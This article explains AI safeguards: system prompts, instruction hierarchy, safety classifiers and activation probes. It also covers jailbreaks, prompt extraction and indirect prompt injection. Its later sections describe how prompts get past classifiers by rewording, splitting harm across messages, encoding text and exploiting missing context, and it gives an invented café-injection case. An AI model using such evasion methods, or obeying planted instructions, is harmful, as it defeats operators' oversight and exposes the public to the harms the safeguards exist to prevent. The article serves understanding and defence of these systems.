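# Jailbreaks against AI safety classifiers and the extraction of system prompts

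## What a system prompt, a safety classifier and a jailbreak are

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the models they offer to the public in several ways. They train the model to decline harmful requests, a process called refusal training. They or their business customers place a block of instructions, the system prompt, before each conversation. For the most dangerous subjects, some companies also run safety classifiers, separate automated systems that assess prompts or answers and can block them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Prompt extraction means recovering a system prompt from a deployed model or its answers. Either can happen without the other, though news reports often treat them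 as one event, partly because the same person may announce both on the same day.

### The text a model reads

Apart from its training, everything a model has to go on in a conversation reaches it as one sequence of text, called its context. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists what the context includes: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's earlier answers, documents and images, descriptions of the tools the model can use, and the results those tools return. At each turn the model receives the whole conversation so far, ending with the new message.

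The developer of a model, or an operator who builds a product on it, writes the system prompt in advance. Much of it is mundane. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the one in the Claude apps supplies current information, such as which models and products the company sells, and encourages habits such as factual and objective discussion. An operator's version might give the assistant a name and a tone and list subjects to avoid.

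Since these instructions sit in the same sequence as the user's messages, the model has to work out which instructions take priority. Markers in the text show where each part came from, and developers train their models to rank the parts. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's ranking, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. An instruction counts only where it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one. (OpenAI splits the advance instructions into a system part and a developer part; both count as the system prompt here.) In the post's example, a developer has asked a maths tutor model to help without giving away the answer. When a student begs for just the solution to a quadratic equation, a model that ranks correctly begins to factorise the equation with the student instead.

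Models learn this ranking in training and sometimes fail to follow it. OpenAI measured how often this happened with GPT-5 Mini, a small model, before and after extra training on such conflicts. The model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between developer and user instructions, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer instructions. These results are a good reason not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, as *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers. It is published by OWASP, a non-profit that produces widely used lists of software security risks.

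### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user pastes the code of a login page into a coding assistant and asks whether it has a security weakness and how someone could exploit it. The person who wrote the page and a thief who has obtained another company's code both have reason to ask this, and they may use exactly the same words.

The request first joins the system prompt in the context. If the operator has written there that the assistant serves professional programmers and may discuss the security of their code, the model is more likely to answer in full. But the system prompt is only text, so it can't detect or block anything itself and works only if the model follows it.

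A classifier may check the request before the model answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, a model that the company released to the public in June 2026 with unusually strict safeguards around cybersecurity and biology. Its classifiers are smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful tasks in requests and potentially harmful material in answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they check files, web search results and the assistant's stored memory as well as the latest message, so a passage in an attachment can trigger a block even if the user never typed it. No classifier can tell from the text what the user intends to do with the answer. Anthropic therefore treats a search for security weaknesses as ambiguous and sets the classifiers to block it, so Fable 5's classifiers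 could well block the question about the login page.

If a request gets through, the next safeguard is the model's refusal training. The model sees the whole context and can do more than comply or refuse. For example, it might point out the weakness and explain how to fix it, but decline to write a working attack. But the same system that reads the user's arguments also decides whether to decline, so a user can try to persuade it. OWASP warns that training a behaviour into a model does not guarantee that the model will always stick to it, and prefers an independent system that inspects the output.

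An output classifier checks the model's answer and can cut it off partway through. Some output classifiers judge the answer alone, but Anthropic has moved to an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards start with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier model.

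In the Claude apps, the system by default sends many blocked requests to a less capable model, which is called fallback, and tells the user it has done so. Claude Opus 4.8 currently takes over requests about offensive cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5 takes over those about biology and chemistry. Both models have their own safeguards. The programmer with the login page would probably still get a useful review, but from a model less able to help a thief. Programmers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface get only the block and a reason for it, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic also blocks some requests without any fallback, including attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

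The last layer works after the conversation is over. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists "offline detection and threat disruption" alongside refusals and classifiers. A human or automated reviewer of logs can notice what a check on one exchange would miss, such as an account asking for the parts of an attack one at a time over several weeks. The review can't take back an answer, but it can change how models respond to the account later. OpenAI, for example, has its models refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic calls the combination of layers "defense in depth", reasoning that each layer is imperfect but an attacker has to beat several.

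### False positives and false negatives

A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless exchange and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Because almost all requests are harmless, even a low rate of false positives affects many people. In an invented example, a classifier sees 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, which makes five false negatives and 999 false positives. More than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless.

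Developers can trade one kind of error for the other. Anthropic chose a large safety margin for Fable 5, blocking many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. At first it blocked nearly everything in biology because useful and dangerous research can look alike, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more careful descriptions of harmless uses, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally catches what it should. If so, more than four in five of the earlier biology blocks were on requests that Anthropic was willing to allow.

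Published error rates can be misread because Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on material outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope. If an honest virologist's question triggers the classifier and falls back to a weaker model, Anthropic considers the classifier to have worked correctly, although most people would call this a false positive.

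### Three events that headlines merge

In a made-up example, a museum runs a treasure hunt for children and offers a chatbot as a guide. The system prompt contains the guide's pirate name and an instruction to be cheerful. The developer has trained the model not to give away the hunt's solutions, which stand in for dangerous material. A separate classifier checks questions and answers and blocks any that deal with a solution.

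One visitor pleads with the guide until the model stops refusing and writes out a solution. The classifier detects the solution and blocks the answer, so the visitor never sees it.

Another visitor words a question so oddly that the classifier does not connect it with the treasure hunt. The question gets past the classifier, but the model understands it and declines to answer, so this visitor also gains nothing.

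A third visitor, curious about the guide's instructions, gets the model to recite them. This visitor now knows the pirate's name and the request for a cheerful tone, but has no solution, and both safeguards still work as before. The visitor would have learned the solutions only if the museum had written them into the system prompt. OWASP warns developers against putting passwords there for the same reason.

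A visitor gets a solution only if the model writes it and the classifier misses it in the same exchange. Reading the system prompt is not required, though it might help someone find a way to make both happen.

Companies and reporters use "jailbreak" to mean different things, which causes confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to get round refusal training and draw out harmful help. OpenAI therefore runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, with the production classifiers switched off, and notes that they measure only one layer. Anthropic used a stricter definition in June 2026, when a well-known hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 and posted what was allegedly its system prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards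 and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The museum's first visitor has got round refusal training, which is central to OpenAI's definition, but falls well short of Anthropic's. A headline such as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) doesn't make clear which of the two somebody has achieved. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the stricter definition, but the distinction behind it is real, because a model's refusals and an independent classifier are separate obstacles, and getting past one doesn't show that an attacker can get past the other.

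### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in scope. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks most harmful tasks in a domain, such as cybersecurity. In the museum, a wording that draws out the answer to one riddle is narrow, and one that works on every riddle is universal.

The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious misuse usually takes many steps. A cyberattack involves finding a weakness, building a tool to exploit it and moving through the victim's network, and an attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to start again at each new obstacle. For this reason, Anthropic rates universal jailbreaks as the most concerning and narrow harmful ones as typically low to moderate in severity, though a single answer could in principle be dangerous enough to rate higher. It ranks minor jailbreaks below both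 because they get a request past the classifiers but reach only the safety margin or, at times, the ambiguous requests next to it. Showing that a jailbreak is universal requires trying it on many different tasks, so a screenshot of one forbidden answer can prove a narrow jailbreak at most.

### Prompt injection

In all the cases so far, the user wants the safeguards to fail, but in prompt injection the user may be the victim. A third party hides instructions in a document, an email or a web page, and the model reads them into its context during an ordinary task. If the model gives them too much weight, it acts for the third party. Suppose the museum's guide looks up the weather for a family and opens a page where a café owner has planted an instruction to recommend the café. If the guide follows it, the family, who asked for nothing improper, may never learn the reason for the recommendation.

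This is usually called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the system prompt, which overlaps with jailbreaking. In the sections that follow, prompt injection means the indirect kind.

A classifier that looks for dangerous subjects is a poor defence against injection, because the result may look innocent, such as a payment, a deleted file or a forwarded message. The main protection inside the model is the ranking of instructions, with tool results at the bottom, and it has improved quickly. In OpenAI's own automated tests, resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. The security firm Gray Swan ran a harder test with 1,810 selected attacks, and counted a scenario as lost if any one of up to 15 attempts succeeded. By that measure, attackers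 succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but part of the gap arises because Gray Swan allowed attackers up to 15 attempts per scenario.

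## How safety classifiers are built and tuned

A safety classifier learns from examples, so its builders must decide what it should treat as dangerous before training it. Anthropic has described how it did this for two generations of its classifiers, from 2025 and January 2026. It designed both to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and later modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on them.

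### Written rules and synthetic examples

The 2025 system started from a list of rules in plain English, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. The rules name kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, they restrict help with acquiring or purifying certain chemicals and permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Anthropic's post about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

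The permitted categories on the list matter as much as the forbidden ones. A classifier trained only on examples of dangerous chemistry may learn to flag chemistry in general, and Sharma and colleagues found that spelling out the harmless categories was essential to keeping false positives down.

The team then had language models turn the rules into training data. They used a model without refusal training, because an ordinary model would have refused to write the harmful examples. It wrote requests for every category on the list, followed by both harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out any refusals. The team expanded this data by translating it, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless requests written by contractors to make the data more like ordinary use.

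Synthetic data makes such a system quick to change, because a developer who learns of a new danger can edit the rules and generate new examples. The classifiers also improved with more data and more kinds of rewriting. However, the model-generated examples may differ from what people really ask. Anthropic's researchers later suggested that training data closer to real traffic could improve the classifiers.

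### Stopping an answer partway through

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The input classifier checks the whole prompt before the model starts answering. It blocks dangerous requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier is not given the prompt and could not decode the answer.

The output classifier's task is harder because it must judge an answer before it is complete. Chatbots stream their answers, which means they display the text as they write it, and users would face a long wait if the classifier held back each answer until it was finished. The classifier therefore produces a new score after every token, which is a word or piece of a word. The score estimates, from the text so far, how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

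A classifier that scores an answer token by token is awkward to train, because the labels apply to whole answers and a harmful answer often starts with harmless words. In use, a single high score ends the answer, so it makes sense to train the classifier on the highest score so far. But then only one token in each answer affects training, which can make it unstable. As a compromise, Sharma and colleagues started by training on every token's own score and gradually shifted to the highest score so far, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

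Anthropic's prototype classifiers prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product. An improved version had a longer list of permitted content, more varied training data, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. Compared with using no classifiers, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant.

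The 44% and 0.38% refusal rates are not quite comparable, because the prototype covered all four kinds of weapon and the improved version covered only chemical ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is still a large improvement, but it shows that a refusal rate can mislead when quoted without the subject that the rules cover.

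### Judging the question and the answer together

If one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer, neither checks how the two fit together. An attacker can exploit this gap, for instance by getting the model to write an answer that looks innocent unless it is read with the question. To narrow the gap, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaces both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks each new batch of tokens in the answer together with everything before it. The system stores its earlier calculations so that it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for each batch.

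The team found that its standard input classifiers also worked well on full exchanges, so it used one unchanged. But this model was larger than the old output classifier, and running it on every answer increased the compute needed for the safeguards by about half.

The team reduced the compute needed by putting a small classifier in front of a large one, an arrangement known as a cascade. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the large one, which decides whether to block it. Because a suspicious exchange gets a second check rather than an immediate refusal, the small classifier can raise many false alarms without disrupting users, so a model that takes little compute is good enough. The team set the small classifier's threshold low, so that it flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier red-teaming.

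The saving is easy to work out. Say that the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The small one is about a third of the size and costs about a third as much. It handles all the traffic, and about 10% goes on to the large one, so the average cost per exchange is:

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of this, or 77%. Escalating half as many exchanges would therefore save only 0.05 units, and any big saving has to come from screening every exchange more efficiently.

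By this calculation, a cascade uses about 2.3 times less compute than running the large classifier on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues measured a 5.4-fold saving over their original exchange classifier, but the updated large classifier alone accounts for a factor of 3. The cascade therefore contributes a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the calculation predicts.

### Reading the model's activations

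The cheaper way to screen everything turned out to be a probe. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces thousands of activations, which the model has to compute anyway. A probe only multiplies them by weights and adds up the results. For the token at position t, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as:

pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

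Here ψₜ (psi) is the list of activations at that token, with all the layers joined end to end. W is a list of weights of the same length, learned in training. A higher activation raises the estimated probability of harm if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and summing the products, and b is a constant added to that sum. The result, zₜ, can be any number and is called a logit. The function σ (sigma), defined as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95%, and −3 becomes about 5%.

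Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, to illustrate how much computation is required. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

A simple probe of this kind has two faults, and the team changed the training to deal with each.

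One fault is that a single odd token can produce a high logit by accident, and in a streaming system one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer. The team therefore averages the logits over a sliding window of M tokens. A window of about 16 worked best, which gives:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The bar marks an averaged logit. Suppose that fifteen tokens in a row have a logit of −2 and the next one has a logit of 8. That last token alone would put the probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average over all sixteen tokens is about −1.4, which corresponds to 20%. Much longer windows did worse, presumably because they also smooth out short passages that really are harmful. When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window. Each new logit updates the average and older ones gradually lose influence, so the system stores only one number.

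The other fault comes from the labels, which again apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns to nerve agents. One has the label "harmful" and the other "harmless". Standard training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although there is nothing wrong with it. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give each token a weight that depends on how strongly the probe suspects harm there:

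loss = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The loss is the quantity that training minimizes. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The function ℓ is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a wrong estimate. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so it is close to 0 for a confident correct estimate and very large for a confident wrong one. Σₜ sums over the tokens, starting with the sixteenth so that every average covers a full window.

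Each token has weight wₜ. The exponential function, exp, makes the weight rise steeply with the logit. Dividing by the sum over all tokens (s runs through the same positions as t) makes the weights add up to 1. The temperature, τ (tau), sets how uneven the weights are. When τ is close to 0, the most suspicious token gets almost all the weight, and when τ is very large, all tokens are weighted almost equally. The team set τ to 1.

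A made-up exchange with three averaged logits, −4, −2 and 3, shows the effect. The weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992, so the loss depends almost entirely on the last token. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.07, because the probe was right about the last token and its low scores for the harmless opening hardly count. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.06, and training would push the probe to flag the opening too. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.03, compared with 1.06 for equal weights. The weighting therefore almost triples the loss for this false alarm, which is reasonable when a false alarm ends the answer.

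The averaging and the weighting each improved results on about 7,000 exchanges from past red-teaming, and using both worked best. The resulting probe nearly matched a separate classifier the team had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small language models, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The final system therefore uses the probe's score twice. The probe first screens all traffic and escalates about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two logits, with 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Because screening takes almost no compute, the average falls to about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.43, which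 agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

### What the refusal and cost figures mean

Anthropic reports that between the two generations, refusals of harmless queries fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, a drop of 87%, and extra computing fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%. The saving in computing is real and large, but the refusal figures are not directly comparable. The 0.38% came from testing classifiers for chemical weapons on a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% came from a trial of a system with broader rules on a month of real traffic in December 2025.

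A fairer comparison is available, because Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design and measured all four systems:

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

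By this measure, refusals fell by about a third between the older design and the final one, though the final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. The probe's main benefit was a much lower cost, along with the best resistance to jailbreaks of the four. The system refuses about one query in 2,000 (0.05%). This figure includes any justified refusals, so the rate for harmless queries alone must be a little lower.

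### Thresholds and the safety margin

All these systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts while false positives stayed below fixed limits. For example, the combination could add no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. Cunningham and colleagues likewise set most of their blocking thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In both cases, the developer first decides how many false positives users will tolerate, then gets as much protection as it can within that limit.

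Anthropic prioritized protection with Fable 5, so it set a large safety margin. The margin affects plain requests and also makes jailbreaks harder.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and clearly harmful requests score at least 65 when worded openly. A threshold of 60 would catch them all. But an attacker could get a request that scores 65 past it by finding an odd wording that lowers the score to 45. A threshold of 30 would still block the reworded request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 30 and 60.

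Fable 5's safeguards blocked many ordinary science questions at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent testers counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards had thus blocked more than a third of the questions. This result is compatible with the 0.05% for the January system because most people's everyday requests have nothing to do with weapons, while GPQA consists entirely of biology, chemistry and physics. Fable 5 also blocked far more of biology than the older rules did.

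### How Fable 5 sorts cybersecurity requests

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards have the same two stages as the January system, a probe followed by a separate classifier, and both scores count towards the decision. The training data differed somewhat. Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model takes many steps with little supervision, because it considers these the route to widespread abuse.

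For such tasks, the timing of the block matters. When Anthropic tested models' ability to build attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. A classifier that monitors a long task can wait for clearer evidence than a single request would provide, but the model does some of the work in the meantime.

The developer also has to decide which cybersecurity work to block, and this is harder than it is for weapons, since defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

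| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins that look for weaknesses), writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
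| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow; most blocks are errors |

Anthropic classifies activities by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders. Some prohibited techniques have legitimate uses, and Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly rely on a few of them. It prohibits them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. High-risk dual use is the hardest category to handle because a paid security tester differs from an attacker in having the system owner's permission, which a classifier can't check from the text.

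The rule for finding vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) is unusual because it depends on what other AI models can do. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but considers finding and fixing the rest useful. A search that counts as high-risk today could therefore become low-risk once a competitor releases a better model. The rule is also hard to teach a classifier, which has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

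Anthropic has moved these boundaries several times. A retrained classifier from June 2026 closed one gap but flagged more harmless coding requests. In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, the text programmers write. It still blocks them in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users. A program's owner normally has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version, so having the source code is a rough sign of permission. The programmer from the previous section who pasted in a login page could now expect Fable to point out the weakness, but probably not to write a working attack. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but still more than with the less capable Opus 5.

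Prompt extraction is not in any of the four categories. Anthropic does not regard it as a cybersecurity risk and does not intend these classifiers to prevent it.

### Rewriting the biology rules

For the August 2026 update of Fable 5's biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the constitution over several weeks, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the classifier on new data made from the new rules.

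Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% as a result, which mostly helps people with everyday questions, such as students, doctors, and patients who want to understand a lab result. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to Opus 5, so the model remains of little use for professional drug development. Anthropic plans to give researchers in that field separate access once it has checked their work.

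Moving the threshold on an existing classifier only trades one kind of error for the other, but retraining can reduce both, for example by teaching the classifier to tell a question about blood tests from one about pathogens. Anthropic presents the August update as this kind of improvement, but the update also moved the boundary to allow more requests. The announcement includes no figure for harmful requests missed before and after, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a smaller safety margin.

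### How other developers do it

OpenAI's published design also runs a classifier that uses little compute before a check that uses more, but this classifier detects a topic rather than jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues, quoting the 2025 GPT-5 system card, describe it as a fast classifier that only determines whether the content is related to biology. If it is, theRESOURCE-intensive check follows. Detecting a topic is simpler than detecting a jailbreak, because a question about viruses is about biology whatever the user's intentions are. However, a topic filter also escalates harmless content, including every student's biology homework. Anthropic may have moved in this direction. It described Fable 5's probe as escalating "suspicious" traffic, but wrote that Fable 5.1's probe escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity.

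*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings shaped the probes that Google now uses on its Gemini models. The study covered only prompts and left answers for later work. Its cascade has two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the request passes, and if it is above the upper one, the system treats the request as an attack. A full language model decides only the cases in between. This design gives the probe more authority than Anthropic's does, because Anthropic's probe can clear an exchange on its own but can't block one. With the language model deciding about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

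Google's main obstacle was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. Averaging is part of the problem, because ten suspicious words in a document of 10,000 barely change an average over the whole document. Google's preferred probe instead averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Anthropic arrived at a similar design by another route, with a probe that also smooths over a few tokens and reacts to the peaks.

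The AI company Reflection AI chose to improve the labels. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for the company's Beam model and adapted Anthropic's weighted loss. But they first had a language model divide each training conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and label each chunk separately. They left a chunk unlabelled if the model could not reach a clear verdict. This deals with the harmless opening more directly than weighting does, because the opening gets its own label. The score can also rise during a harmful request and fall again when the model refuses, so the system need not block the refusal.

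Their probe also has a small memory, updated at every token, so earlier parts of a conversation influence the current score. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text of the same conversations. It slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% but needed an extra graphics processor. The test allowed false alarms on up to 5% of harmless conversations, fifty times the 0.1% that Anthropic used. But Alfano and colleagues chose harmless conversations that were hard to tell from attacks, while WildChat consists of ordinary chat, so these rates don't show which probe is more accurate.

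The companies disagree, at least in emphasis, about how much probes help against a determined attacker. Anthropic argues that tricking a model into a harmful answer is easier than manipulating its internal activations. Kramár and colleagues are more pessimistic. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and cite other research suggesting that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible.

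## Why some prompts get past a classifier

A classifier can judge only the text it receives, and its judgment depends on the ability and threshold its developer gave it. The developers' papers describe five resulting weaknesses and, for each, a design change that reduces it.

### Half of the exchange is missing

A classifier that reads only the answer can miss a problem that is clear when the question is included. Suppose a child asks the museum's guide which painting hides the next clue, and the guide replies that it is the one to the left of the door. The reply gives away the solution, but on its own it looks like ordinary directions inside a museum. A classifier that reads only the prompt can miss a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

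Cunningham and colleagues retested Anthropic's 2025 design and found that attackers can produce such answers on purpose. They addressed this with the exchange classifier, in which red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as in the 2025 design.

### The harm is spread over harmless pieces

An attacker can scatter a harmful request across a long document so that no single passage reveals it. Cunningham and colleagues found that such prompts got past the input classifier. But the model usually has to put the pieces together to answer, and an exchange classifier can often detect the request then because it reads the answer as the model writes it.

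The pieces may also arrive in separate messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines harm as direct if one message is enough to realise a harmful intent. In a decomposition attack, several messages realise the intent only in combination. For example, a museum visitor could ask which rooms face north, which have a clock and which opened last year, and work out where the treasure is from three answers that the guide ought to give anyone.

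Monitoring the whole conversation, or everything an account has asked, helps, but harm that builds up slowly is hard to recognise even with the full text. The probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred for Gemini missed 8.6% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 26.3% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. Its training data had included both kinds. When an agent is doing the work, a monitor may be able to detect the harm earlier. According to the benchmark paper, an agent working through a decomposed task typically does something harmful, such as accessing login details, several requests before it receives the last piece.

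### The text is unlike the training examples

A classifier may recognise a dangerous request in plain English but miss the same request in an unfamiliar form, so Anthropic translates and rewrites its training examples in many ways. Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers from models of five sizes. The larger ones caught more attacks, and the larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on kinds of attack that were absent from training. Refusal training has a similar weakness. In the team's early experiments, models trained to resist known attacks in ordinary text did not reliably resist attacks in code, which was one reason the team turned to classifiers.

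An unfamiliar form can help a prompt get past a classifier even when it isn't a disguise. Google tested its probes on attacks in very long prompts that consisted mostly of harmless code. One older design missed 88% of these attacks, compared with 10% of short ones, and another missed 99%, compared with 14%. Google's redesigned probe missed only 3% of the long attacks.

Some of the other new designs missed almost no long attacks but flagged between 6.5% and 82% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the preferred probe. Judged only on missed attacks, even the design that flagged 82% would have ranked among the best.

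### The guard understands less than the model

Checking every exchange with a classifier as capable as the protected model could double the cost of running the service, so developers use smaller ones. A smaller classifier may not be able to interpret everything the protected model can.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could read some encoded questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic trained the separate classifier in its January 2026 system from Haiku 4.5. The classifier could still have blocked those questions, because Anthropic trains its classifiers to block messages for being in code, without working out what they say.

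Larger models are not always better classifiers. Google also tested three general-purpose Gemini models as classifiers. The smallest, Flash Lite, missed 55% of the attacks in very long prompts, which fits the theory that smaller classifiers miss more. But the largest, Pro, missed 13%, while the mid-sized Flash missed only 6%.

A probe also narrows the gap, because it can use what the protected model has already computed about the text. But a probe like Anthropic's only takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can miss information they encode nonlinearly.

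### The threshold has to suit ordinary users

Some harmful requests get through without any disguise, because a threshold that caught them all would block too many harmless ones. Google's method makes the trade explicit. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimizes

error = (50F + 5M) / 55

where F is the share of ordinary requests that the probe flags and M is the share of attacks that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces M and raises F. Because F counts ten times as much, a lower threshold is worthwhile only if M falls by more than ten times the rise in F. The preferred probe ended up flagging 0.7% of ordinary requests in the test and missing the 8.6% of short attacks mentioned above.

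The weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so the weights are less generous to users than they may look. If 100 of a million requests are attacks, catching one more attack lowers M by one percentage point. That justifies raising F by up to 0.1 percentage points, which means blocking about 1,000 more harmless requests.

Attackers can also reword a request until it looks borderline. Rewording requests to look harmless was one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports from Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming programme. The other was getting the model to write very long answers, which could score well just by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, and that the participants had mainly exploited the grading.

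A developer can respond with a larger safety margin or, at less expense to legitimate users, with a second check on suspicious exchanges.

### What getting past the classifier costs the attacker

An attacker who gets past the classifier still needs a useful answer, which is harder for the model to give when it has to piece together a scattered question and disguise its reply. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Guessing would score about 25%, since each question has four options. The first attack left the model only slightly better than chance, and the second left it with about half of its advantage over guessing.

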